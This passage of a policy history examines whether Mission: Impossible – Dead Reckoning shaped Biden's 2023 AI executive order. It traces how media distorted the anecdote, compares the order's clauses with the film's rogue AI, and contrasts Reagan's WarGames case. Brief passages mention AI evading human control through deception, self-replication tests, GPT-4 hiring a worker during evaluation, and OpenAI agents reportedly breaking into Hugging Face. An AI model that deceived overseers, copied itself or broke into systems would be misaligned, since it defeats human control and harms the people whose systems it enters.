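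These accounts don't contradict one another, and all of them could be partly right. But they share a bias, because each credits someone the source worked with or was profiling. Levy's own explanation is less personal. He wrote that the order came about "because ChatGPT had stunned the world." That can also explain why other governments were acting, which Biden's evening at Camp David can't. On the day Biden signed, officials from the Group of Seven industrial nations agreed to their own AI safety principles, and Britain was about to open its summit.

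Reed was also in the room in June for a meeting with advocates at the Fairmont. Fortune lists some of the people Biden was to meet there, including Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media companies; Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI; and Jim Steyer, chief executive of the children's media group Common Sense Media, where Reed now runs the AI work. Advocates like these had been pressing the White House about real products, with arguments that staff could follow up. None of the entertainment sites that covered the film night mentioned them in a headline.

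### From a detail to a cause

Drezner is sympathetic to the people he criticizes. He has written a book that uses zombies to explain theories of international relations, and he teaches how popular culture can inform policymaking, so he accepts that films can matter. He understands why the Associated Press used the anecdote, because Reed had told it on the record and readers know much more about a *Mission: Impossible* film than about AI. In context, among all the meetings, it was "an interesting but hardly critical part" of the order's history. Other outlets then put it in headlines written to attract search traffic and left out the meetings. Social media spread the story further, and it became what Drezner calls a stylized fact, a simplified claim that people repeat as though it were established.

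The wording of five outlets shows how far the anecdote travelled. Drezner's list supplies the headlines from Entertainment Weekly, People and the Times.

| Outlet | Wording | What it adds to the Associated Press article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Associated Press (Boak and O'Brien) | Reed: Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" | (the original) |
| Fortune (Hagy and Jones) | "a key factor driving Biden's new order" | The film helped cause the order, and the White House revealed this |
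| The A.V. Club | "apparently started taking AI seriously after watching" | Biden had not taken AI seriously before |
| Entertainment Weekly | "signs executive order on AI after watching new Mission: Impossible movie" | Nothing that is literally false, but "after" invites the reader to think "because" |
| People | "Felt More Pressure to Create AI Safeguards" | The film pushed Biden toward making policy |
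| The Times of London | "stoked Joe Biden's AI fears" | His fears definitely grew |

Of the six headlines Drezner gathered, only those from Entertainment Weekly and People mention the order or the safeguards, so his complaint that all six "suggest that the film inspired the executive order" is too hard on some of them. Like the Times, Deadline and IGN described only Biden's state of mind, with headlines that his concern grew and that he was more worried. Those two headlines are overconfident paraphrases of Reed, but not unfair ones.

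The boldest versions came from outlets that weren't on his list, including Fortune. ComicBook.com, in *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI*, wrote that Biden was "inspired to issue such an order after watching" the film. The Mary Sue wrote in *It Took a Tom Cruise Movie for Joe Biden To Get Serious* that "we now know the reason for this new initiative." Uproxx, in *Did Tom Cruise Save Humanity From A Robot Takeover?*, said outright that Biden might not have been so worried if he hadn't seen the film, whereas Reed's conditional had assumed he was already worried.

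Drezner also charged that the retellings contained no information about the order beyond what the Associated Press had reported. That is a little too strong, since several of them quoted the signing ceremony or experts on the order, but he is right about the film. IndieWire, Fortune, People, Business Insider, Futurism, the Independent, The A.V. Club, GameSpot, ComicBook.com, Gizmodo and Military.com all printed Reed's sentence. None of the eleven had a second witness, a date for the screening or a new comment from the White House about it.

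The outlets mostly added padding around the same quotation. In IndieWire, Bergeson (2023) included remarks by the director Nicolas Winding Refn about his quarrels with ChatGPT. In Futurism, Tangermann reused an earlier Washington Post interview in which Alex Hanna, a researcher, called the Entity "absurd." Jared Keller, in Military.com's *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security*, told the story of Ronald Reagan and the 1983 film *WarGames*, a separate case with its own evidence. Hagy and Jones did more than most. They talked to experts about the order's legal force and acknowledged that the date of the viewing was unclear and that the order had been months in the making, which undermines their article's headline. Fortune had also published the full morning version of the Associated Press article two days earlier, including the sentence about labeling.

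Kilander, in the Independent, stayed closest to that version. According to his headline, the film night fuelled Biden's concerns, but the article covers the council and Cabinet meetings before it gets to Reed, and it reports that AI-made images and audio prompted Biden to push for labels. Anyone who read to the end would have had a roughly accurate sense of how much the film mattered. So an outlet could retell the story without misleading readers, even with no new reporting, if it started from the morning text and kept the context.

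Drezner quoted the passage from the evening version, which lacks the labeling sentence, so he defended the original article without the paragraph that would have helped him most. The aggregators weren't solely responsible for the lost context, since the Associated Press had already cut some of it within hours, in a version headlined *Biden wants to move fast on AI safeguards*.

#### Who said it, and when

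Small errors in the retellings tended to make the story stronger. The A.V. Club and GameSpot's *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Increased President Biden's Worries About AI* called Reed the White House chief of staff, which was Zients's job. Best Life's headline had already attributed one aide's remark to the White House with the words "White House Says," and Modern Diplomacy's *White House says 'Mission: Impossible' increased Joe Biden's concerns about AI* (2023) did the same. Both Modern Diplomacy and IndieWire also attributed the phrase "profoundly curious" to Reed, although it is Boak and O'Brien's own narration.

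Some writers attributed the causal claim itself to Reed. In People, Chamlee wrote that the order "came about in part due to the villain" and added, "That's according to" Reed. Keller wrote that the order was "in part inspired by" the film, "according to a White House official," and that the screening "particularly alarmed" the president. Reed had used "alarmed" about the real technology. (Keller also called the Entity Russian-made, a mistake the film's opening encourages.) These two articles are more misleading than a joke headline because readers have no reason to doubt a claim attributed to a named official.

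Accounts also differed on when Biden saw the film. Boak and O'Brien wrote "one weekend." Hagy and Jones and Chamlee wrote "recently," while Tangermann and Millard, in an op-ed, wrote "earlier this year." The New Daily's *AI's dangers* (2023), an Australian column, opened with Biden going to Camp David and watching the film "before issuing last week's Executive Order," as if he had watched it to prepare. In January 2024, ten weeks after the signing, The Regulatory Review wrote that Biden issued the order "soon after" the film and that he had picked the film himself, a detail that isn't in the Associated Press article. Nobody had learned anything new about the date. Placing the viewing closer to the signing makes it easier to take the film for the cause, even though a later viewing would have left less time for it to change anything.

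Some of the confusion arose because writers relied on other outlets' accounts. Gizmodo credited the news to Variety and Time and said Biden's worry about voice cloning grew after the film, a link that Reed never made. Uproxx noted that Variety had taken the detail from the Associated Press article. Tangermann credited "a recent PBS interview" with Reed that doesn't seem to have existed. PBS had republished the Associated Press article on its website, which probably caused the mistake.

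#### Jokes that later writers took seriously

Many of the first retellings were jokes, and their writers softened their claims about the film's influence further down. The A.V. Club conceded that it "wasn't exclusively the movie" that had convinced Biden, then joked about what he might achieve if Ethan Hunt fought gerrymandering. Popverse's *Tom Cruise's Mission: Impossible influences how the US will regulate the development of AI* called the influence "slight" in its opening paragraph. The Michigan radio station WFMK used the phrase "partially inspired." These outlets' regular readers presumably understood the joking tone.

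Retellings preserved the claim better than its tone. The Regulatory Review, a policy journal, opened a serious guide to the order with the film night. Millard's op-ed called the order perhaps "the only presidential executive order ever inspired by Tom Cruise," a joke that depends on the inspiration being real. About a year after the signing, Intelligize's *Trump Seemingly Poised to Relax Regulation of AI* introduced new federal advice on AI in critical infrastructure by asking whether readers remembered the anecdote. "The story goes," it continued, that Biden issued the order after watching Ethan Hunt fight rogue software. It dated the order to November 2023, a month late.

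## What the dated record and the text of the order show

None of the outlets that retold the film night could date it, but White House records leave only a few possible dates. The most likely weekend, in mid-July 2023, was five days before the administration announced that it was already developing an executive order.

### The Camp David weekends

The official log of Biden's activities (White House, 2023) lists four stays at Camp David between June 13 and October 27. The first two, June 24 to 25 and June 30 to July 4, came before *Dead Reckoning* opened on July 12. The third, from Friday, July 14, to Sunday, July 16, was during the film's opening weekend. The last was on the night of Thursday, August 17, the day before he hosted the leaders of Japan and South Korea there.

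The Associated Press article placed the screening on "one weekend," so if Biden saw the film after it opened, July 14–16 is the only weekend that fits. He had returned on the night of July 13 from a NATO summit in Lithuania and a visit to Finland. His movements that weekend appear in pool reports, the notes that one reporter following the president shares with the rest of the press. *Pool Reports of July 14, 2023* (Puzzanghera, 2023) records his helicopter taking off from the White House at 1:33 p.m. on Friday, and *Pool Reports of July 16, 2023* (Petrizzo, 2023) records him leaving Camp David at 7:38 p.m. on Sunday, which left Friday and Saturday evenings free.

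RedState, a conservative site quoted in The Washington Times (2023), counted Camp David visits on the last weekend of June and three weekends in July, which matches the log. The site was complaining about Biden's time off, so it had no reason to leave a weekend out.

The log doesn't show whether Biden watched the film that weekend. It lists no films at Camp David, and it mentions his trip to see *Oppenheimer* on August 1 because he and his wife went to a public cinema in Delaware. Reporters can't see what the president does at Camp David. In *Pool Reports of June 25, 2023*, DeFrank (2023) had to ask the press office how he was spending his day there. The log also omits the long Oval Office review of the order on October 26. Its entry for that day covers the shootings in Maine and a meeting with the new House speaker, but not AI. So the absence of *Dead Reckoning*, or of Reed's name, from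 the July entries means very little.

The *Oppenheimer* trip complicates the counterfactual. If Biden saw *Dead Reckoning* in mid-July, then about two weeks later he saw a film about scientists and the weapon they come to fear. Even without the Entity, he would have seen an alarming film about technology that summer.

### What each date would imply

A June screening would have required an early copy from the studio. Biden could have had one, because the film premiered in Rome on June 19 and studios have lent films to presidents for decades. But he spent much of the weekend of June 24–25 taking updates and calling other leaders after the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary army, mutinied. The five-day stay over Independence Day is more plausible. Either date would give the film the most time to influence the order, about four months before the signing. But no one has reported that Biden had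 an early copy, and even the June weekend came after his meetings with technology executives in May and AI experts in June.

A screening on August 17, a Thursday and the day before a summit, would have come ten weeks before the order was signed. The White House had already publicly promised the order, and Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, had indicated that work on it was speeding up. The film could still have affected the wording or added some urgency, but it couldn't have started the work.

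An autumn screening is the easiest to rule out. Biden did not stay at Camp David between August 18 and the final review of the order on October 26. If Reed was right that Biden watched the film there, articles saying he watched it "recently" or just before signing were wrong by at least ten weeks, and probably by fifteen.

That leaves July 14–16, which closely fits the headline version of the story. Biden returned to Washington on the night of Sunday, July 16, and by Friday, July 21, his staff were telling the public about an executive order.

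### What the White House had done before the film opened

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 4, 2022 | The White House publishes its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 16, 2023 | Biden signs an order telling agencies to root out bias in new technology, including AI |
| March 2023 | Prabhakar shows Biden ChatGPT |
| May 4, 2023 | The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI come to the White House |
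| June 20, 2023 | Biden meets AI experts in San Francisco |
| July 12, 2023 | *Dead Reckoning* opens in the United States |
| July 14–16, 2023 | Biden spends the weekend at Camp David |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make safety commitments, and the White House announces that it is developing an order |
| August 17–18, 2023 | Biden hosts a summit at Camp David |
| October 26, 2023 | Biden and his aides review and finalize the order |
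| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the order |
| November 1, 2023 | Britain's AI safety summit opens |

The administration had been publishing AI policy for nine months when the film came out. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights set out five non-binding principles for automated systems, such as protection from discrimination and the option of dealing with a human instead. It was mostly about software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. In May 2023 Prabhakar's office asked the public to comment on a national AI strategy by July 7.

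The May 4 meeting shows why an advance schedule is poor evidence of what a president did. Hauf (2023), in *Biden lightens his White House schedule, lets Harris take lead*, reported for Fox News that Biden was not on the list of attendees. He dropped in anyway and told the executives about "enormous danger." The day after the San Francisco meeting, the White House press release *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023) described him as stressing the urgency with which his administration had moved on AI. Staff write such things about every president, but the release shows that urgency was the official theme three weeks before *Dead Reckoning* opened.

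The most useful document is the White House's July 21 fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to test their systems before release, protect their models from theft and develop ways to mark AI-made content. It also stated that the administration was "currently developing an executive order."

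Officials had already negotiated with seven competing companies and consulted twenty foreign governments about the commitments, which must have taken weeks, and the fact sheet presents the order as the next step in the same program. Because "currently developing" gives no starting date, a film on Saturday could conceivably have led to that sentence on Friday, but only if the White House had planned everything else in the announcement and added the order during the last five days.

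The Associated Press account supports the same conclusion. In the passage Drezner quoted, Boak and O'Brien described "months of meetings that led up to drafting the order." If staff were drafting by July 21, most of those months came before the film opened.

In an Axios (2023) report that Friday, Zients said the government should be "pulling every lever" to regulate AI and that new legislation would also be necessary. According to *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* (Smith, 2023), a reporter at the announcement jokingly asked the technology executives whether they were real or AI. In his speech, Biden used social media as his example of the harm that powerful technology can do without safeguards. This was his first big speech on AI after the most likely screening, so it would have been a natural time to mention the film.

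An effect on the order's pace is harder to rule out. The work did speed up in the summer, and Prabhakar's comments in August came about four weeks after the most likely screening. But the British government had announced its summit in June, the fact sheet of July 21 mentions the summit, and Biden signed the order two days before it opened. If the administration wanted to arrive with a finished policy, the summit was its deadline, and the film isn't needed to explain the date.

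### What the order required

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Its strictest provisions rest on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model," meaning a large general-purpose model that could do serious damage to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws.

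Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical definition, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if they exceeded a cutoff of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

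Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biden's staff evidently thought that a fairly small model could be dangerous if it was trained on enough biological data. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies also had to share the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier to develop or use biological weapons. The Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether AI could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

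The order addressed the use of AI in both hacking and cyber defense. Companies had to report whether their models could find and exploit software flaws, and American cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who trained powerful models on their machines. The Defense and Homeland Security departments had 180 days to run pilot projects that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

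The section on fake content required less than Biden's speech at the signing might suggest. It directed the Commerce Department to study how to label and detect AI-made material and to write guidance on doing so. It also called for agencies to start labeling their own output, but it did not require private companies to watermark images.

Much of the rest concerned everyday harms. The order committed the government to enforcing civil rights law against biased software in hiring, housing and health care, and cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as something to build on. It called for workers to have a say in how employers use AI, including through collective bargaining, and warned against excessive surveillance at work.

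Politics can explain this breadth. Drezner quoted Brendan Bordelon of Politico, who wrote that the order had "something to address nearly every concern" and saw its scale as an attempt to paper over the tension between Washington's rival AI factions. Some of those factions worried about discrimination and others about catastrophe. An order meant to satisfy both would have included a passage on losing control of AI whether or not the president had seen the film.

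### The Entity and the order, clause by clause

The table pairs the Entity's main actions with the closest provisions of the order. The last column gives an earlier example of the same idea in policy.

| What the Entity does | Nearest provision | Earlier appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceives a submarine crew and hides from its makers | Definition of dangerous models, which mentions evading human control | A policy paper of July 6, 2023 |
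| Spreads from a submarine to the world's networks | Reports on tests for self-replication | Tests of GPT-4 before March 2023 |
| Breaks into intelligence databases | Reports on hacking ability; AI to find flaws in government software | Orders on foreign hacking since 2015 |
| Imitates Benji's voice | Guidance on labeling and watermarking | The company commitments of July 21, 2023 |
| Begins as an American cyber weapon | Very little; the order left military and intelligence AI to a later memorandum | None needed |
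| Takes over nuclear arsenals (sequel only) | Nothing on who decides to launch | The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review |

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model is the closest match to the Entity. The Federal Register text gives three examples of how such a model could be dangerous. It could help non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation." The third example also describes the Entity.

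The wording, however, comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, which argued that governments should regulate the most capable models. Its four examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert design biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, and evading human control through deception and obfuscation. The order Biden signed describes the last of these in nearly the same words. The paper appeared on July 6, six days before *Dead Reckoning* opened. Both documents pair "deception" with "obfuscation" in a list that also contains the other two items, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, though the general idea alone could be.

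Biden's staff left out the paper's remaining example, mass-produced disinformation tailored to individuals. The omission is evidence against the film having shaped the definition, because control over what people believe is the Entity's most distinctive power. A writer thinking of Kittridge's speech about controlling the truth would have been least likely to drop that example. The staff more likely left it out from legal or political caution, since rules about persuasive speech raise First Amendment problems.

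How the phrase got from the paper to the order is less clear. One co-author, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, also sat on Biden's council of science advisers, which discussed AI at two meetings in 2023. That is a possible but unproven route, and the White House has not published the drafts that would settle it.

The idea was already common among AI researchers. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which listed deception and "self-proliferation" among the abilities that developers should test for. The evaluators who had GPT-4 hire an errand worker were checking whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. In the full text of the July 21 commitments, the companies agree to test whether models can replicate themselves, and the order asks for the results of similar tests.

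The control clause also had little practical effect. While the interim rule applied, companies had to report if they had used more than 10^26 operations, whether or not their model could deceive people. Under another part of the definition, a model counts as dangerous even if its maker has trained it to refuse harmful requests. Commenting on this part, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained that others can strip out such training for a few hundred dollars (Scharre, 2023). In that case a person misuses the model, whereas the Entity can act without human help.

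The film and the order are also less alike on faked voices than they seem. A watermark helps when ordinary people use commercial software that adds one, but it would not stop a machine that writes its own software from fooling Ethan Hunt. Someone who took the Venice scene as a warning would have needed a different remedy, such as a way for colleagues to verify each other. The Associated Press had already traced the labeling provisions to the fakes that Biden saw in briefings.

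The film and the order differ most on who is responsible for dangerous AI. The Entity comes from an American agency, but the order's safety guidelines were for private developers and excluded AI that forms part of a national security system. Section 4.8 called for a separate memorandum on military and intelligence uses. Governments routinely separate civilian from classified systems, so the exclusion doesn't suggest anything sinister. But a president worried about rogue AI after seeing the film would have had good reason to start with his own intelligence agencies, which the order mostly leaves for later.

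This comparison can't rule out that the film affected some sentence in the order. Biden might have been worried enough to tell his staff to keep a passage that somebody wanted to cut. It does show that every provision resembling the Entity has a plausible origin that doesn't involve the film, and that the provision with the most distinctive wording has an origin that predates the film.

### Nuclear weapons

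The Entity's seizure of nuclear arsenals, the part of the story audiences might most expect a president to act on, happens only in the 2025 sequel.

American policy on human control of nuclear weapons is older than both films. The Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Defense Department's main statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the State Department included a similar principle in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join. In April 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to prevent autonomous systems from launching nuclear weapons.

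Biden's order has several passages about nuclear dangers, but they concern AI helping people make weapons, not AI launching them. The launch question came up in the work that followed from section 4.8. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum issued that October, opens by stating that it fulfills that section. A companion framework, issued the same day, forbids agencies from using AI in a way that removes the human from those critical actions, in wording that follows the 2022 review almost exactly.

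So the rule that looks most like a response to the Entity was a restatement of a two-year-old policy, seven months before the Entity touched a missile on screen. In between, the language had actually become weaker in one place. When the State Department published a revised declaration in November 2023, which dozens of countries went on to endorse, the nuclear principle was gone. If *Dead Reckoning* had made the administration more anxious about machines and nuclear weapons, that would have been an odd moment to drop it. (The usual explanation is that it made the declaration easier for other governments to sign.)

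### Revocation, and Trump's orders

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which also canceled dozens of Biden's directives on unrelated subjects. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The reporting provisions, which most resembled a defense against the Entity, never got beyond an interim form because the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but did not finalize it.

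In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) argues that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that fifty different sets of state rules make it harder for American companies, especially start-ups, to win. It also objects to a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, one of the main concerns of Biden's order.

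Trump partially returned to oversight six months later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of June 2, states that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also brings "new national security considerations." The government previews a model for up to 30 days before the company releases it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

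In his June order, Trump asks for cooperation and rules out any mandatory license or permit, whereas Biden required reports. Biden's interim threshold was an amount of computing power. Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of what they can do. That test covers only hacking and omits biological weapons and the evasion of human control, two of the three dangers in Biden's definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

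The contents of the June order make it fairly clear that officials were worried that AI models had become good at hacking. It gives agencies 30 days to strengthen their networks and sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws. It promises to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, and it directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests that officials were concerned about a particular product as well as a general trend.

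Neither document mentions a film. That proves little, because Biden's order doesn't mention one either, and people connected it with *Mission: Impossible* only because of Reed's remark to a reporter. The comparison is still useful. Trump had dismissed Biden's approach, and his party opposed it, but he ended up wanting early government access to powerful models after they became more capable. A film isn't needed to explain that change. The comparison is weaker evidence about 2023, when the models were far less capable and a president might have needed more persuading.

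Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on September 29, 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that it came with an agreement with AI companies, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The timing does not prove that the breach led to the order, though the breach is an obvious possible cause. Timing also does not prove that Biden's weekend at Camp David led to his order.

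## Other leaders whose policies were credited to films, novels or scenarios

Biden is one of several leaders who, according to journalists, aides or the leaders themselves, were influenced by a story when making policy. For each case, the questions are who says the story mattered and how long after the event they said it, whether any document from the time confirms it, and what the government did next and whether it was already doing it. Ronald Reagan's case is the best one to test, because a question he asked as president supposedly started a review, and the US government has since declassified much of the paperwork.

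### Reagan, *WarGames* and computer security

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into the main computer of NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on June 3, 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, described the evening in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan, who used to come to his parents' dinner parties.

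*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Kaplan (2016), gives the best-known account of what followed. The next Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen *WarGames* and described the plot at length while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. According to Kaplan, the question set off a series of memos and studies that led, 15 months later, to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a classified policy on protecting telecommunications and computers.

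Kaplan was writing 33 years after the event, from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. When he told the story on public radio, his interviewer admitted having thought it apocryphal (WRVO, 2016). Other accounts support the first half of the story. According to Movie Mom's *Wired's 25th Anniversary Tribute to 'Wargames'*, Lou Cannon, who covered Reagan for the Washington Post, also described him retelling the plot to members of Congress. In Cannon's version, Reagan interrupted a discussion of the MX missile. Weinberg also remembered Reagan raising the film with congressmen, but he attributed the question "Could that really happen?" to Nancy Reagan, just after the film ended. Kaplan is the main source for the exchange with Vessey.

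Even so, this is much better evidence that a film affected a president's concern than anyone has produced for Biden. Within four days of the screening, Reagan did something unusual in front of people who had no reason to flatter the film, whereas nobody has described Biden mentioning the Entity to anyone.

The link to NSDD-145 is weaker, because the government was already working on computer security. In 1967, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the Pentagon, had warned about the security of networked computers. In 1972, a team testing an intelligence database took control of it from a distant terminal, according to *American Cryptology Book IV*, an internal history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The Pentagon opened a computer security center at the NSA on January 1,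 1981.

Work on computer security had already sped up in the spring of 1983. On April 8, officials met to plan a computer security project for all the intelligence agencies, and a senior CIA official agreed that they needed a better policy, according to a memo released by the CIA (1983). The existing policy was three months old. The CIA's *Director of Central Intelligence Security Committee Computer Security Subcommittee* (1983) contains the minutes of the subcommittee's 154th meeting, held on May 20, two weeks before *WarGames* opened.

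The drafting records complicate Kaplan's account further. They include an early version of the directive, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a routing sheet dated September 7. The official who filled in the sheet wrote that Kenneth de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite President Jimmy Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, about eleven weeks after Vessey's reported answer, and the NSA supplied the draft. The official did not mention the film, Vessey or a request from the president.

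If the film affected the policy's content, it most likely did so through the addition of computers to what had been a telecommunications policy. The routing sheet describes this as a significant change of scope, and the CIA fought it. Its staff objected in *Comparison of Proposed NSDO with PD-24* that the new text covered every automated system in the government, including word processors, and gave the NSA's director power over other agencies' standards. The CIA's deputy director persuaded the drafters to drop computer security, but by February 1984 the NSA had written another version that, a CIA official complained, had "all the things we were against in the earlier version."

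The CIA took computers out of the directive, which would have been awkward if everyone involved had seen it as Reagan's response to *WarGames*, since he had asked about that subject. The NSA, which had run the computer security center for three years and stood to gain authority, put them back in. Still, a routing sheet is weak evidence of a president's motives. De Graffenreid may have convened his group because Vessey's inquiry had made the subject fashionable in the White House, and the papers would look the same either way.

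Kaplan and the NSA's historians also disagree about who was responsible for the directive. Kaplan names Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who had drafted Vessey's answer, as its main author. The NSA history credits a "coterie" of National Security Council staff led by de Graffenreid. It attributes their success to Soviet interception of American communications, poor security at the Moscow embassy, worry about computer break-ins, and the exposure of the Walker spy ring, and does not mention *WarGames* among the reasons. The Walker case can't have been a cause, since the FBI arrested John Walker in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive. The history can therefore be wrong, and its NSA readers would have cared more about Soviet interception than about a film.

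Real hackers are another possible cause. In the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that a group of young people in Milwaukee, who called themselves the 414s after their area code, had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. In November the director of the NSA (1983) told his staff that "recent media focus" had spread concern about computer security, and he used the publicity to reaffirm a mission the agency had held for two years. Reporters discussed the film and the break-ins in terms of each other, so it's hard to separate their effects.

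The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), which Reagan signed on September 17, 1984, is about foreign governments, terrorists and criminals intercepting information. It isn't much like the film, and it doesn't discuss anyone launching missiles by mistake. The closest resemblance is an instruction to concentrate at first on computers connected to telecommunications systems, the kind of connection the boy uses to get into NORAD, but that is also a natural place to start when rewriting a telecommunications policy.

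Congress objected to the power the directive gave the NSA over civilian computers and took most of it away in 1987. MEL Magazine wrongly says that privacy concerns stopped the committee created by the directive from ever forming. The NSA history describes the committee at work, with a secretariat in NSA offices.

*WarGames* had a more visible effect in Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees showed clips from it while considering the first federal anti-hacking laws in 1984, and that lawmakers treated it as a realistic picture of the threat. The clips helped explain the issue and possibly did more, since legislators who had never used a computer may have needed them to understand what they were voting on.

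*WarGames* very probably made Reagan ask about computer security, and it may have helped the people who already wanted a stronger policy. But it probably wasn't the origin of NSDD-145, because even without the film, de Graffenreid and the NSA would have had a six-year-old directive to replace and a new mission to expand.

Lasker and his co-writer had consulted Ware about WarGames, and he assured them that the plot was plausible because officers left a line open to work from home on weekends. Ware's own warnings had made little headway before the film brought them to the president. The sociologist David Kirby calls this the "WarGames effect." He says scientists advise filmmakers partly because they hope to frighten the public into supporting their cause.

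### Reagan and *The Day After*

Four months after *WarGames*, Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for October 10, he wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." About 100 million Americans saw the film when ABC broadcast it on November 20.

Reagan is the only leader discussed here who left a written reaction from the day he saw the film, and his diary entry is strong evidence of how it affected his mood. It is weaker evidence that the film changed his policy. The fan wiki page All The Tropes' *The Day After/Awesome* credits the film with a major role in world policy on nuclear weapons. But it also quotes the end of the same entry, where Reagan concludes that the country must do all it can to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war, which he already believed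 before he watched the film.

Reagan mentioned the film in his diary again on November 18, two days before the broadcast. He called it anti-nuclear propaganda and wrote that the administration would use it to show why the country should keep doing what it was doing. His secretary of state, George Shultz, went on ABC right after the film to make that case. Gizmodo concludes that Reagan thought the film vindicated his tough policy toward the Soviet Union.

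Historians disagree about what happened next. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer argued that Reagan turned toward dialogue with Moscow in a conciliatory speech in January 1984, more than a year before the reformer Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. She attributed the turn partly to *The Day After* and two other shocks that autumn. Reagan was briefed on the real American plan for nuclear war, and he saw evidence that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November that practiced the release of nuclear weapons, had frightened Soviet leaders.

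The other shocks make it hard to measure how much the film influenced Reagan. In documents posted by the National Security Archive (2013), a research group in Washington, he responds to reports of the Soviet war scare by wondering whether "maybe they are scared of us" and wanting to meet the Soviet leaders face to face. That reasoning came from intelligence, since the film was about Kansas and would not have told him what Moscow feared. He later wrote in his memoirs that the war-plan briefing resembled the ABC film in several ways, so the film may have made the briefing more vivid, or the briefing may have made the film seem more credible.

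Paul Lettow argued in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that the president's hatred of these weapons was much older. A reviewer in War on the Rocks found that the State Department's published records for 1985–1988 confirm his commitment to abolishing them. Weinberg, a former aide who often watched films with the Reagans, said that the president's views on nuclear weapons and the Soviets were settled well before any of their film nights. Weinberg's loyalty may have influenced his account, but there is independent support for it. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes Reagan's crash course in nuclear command in November 1981. In a 1982 war exercise, he watched simulated Soviet missiles wipe out American cities on a map.

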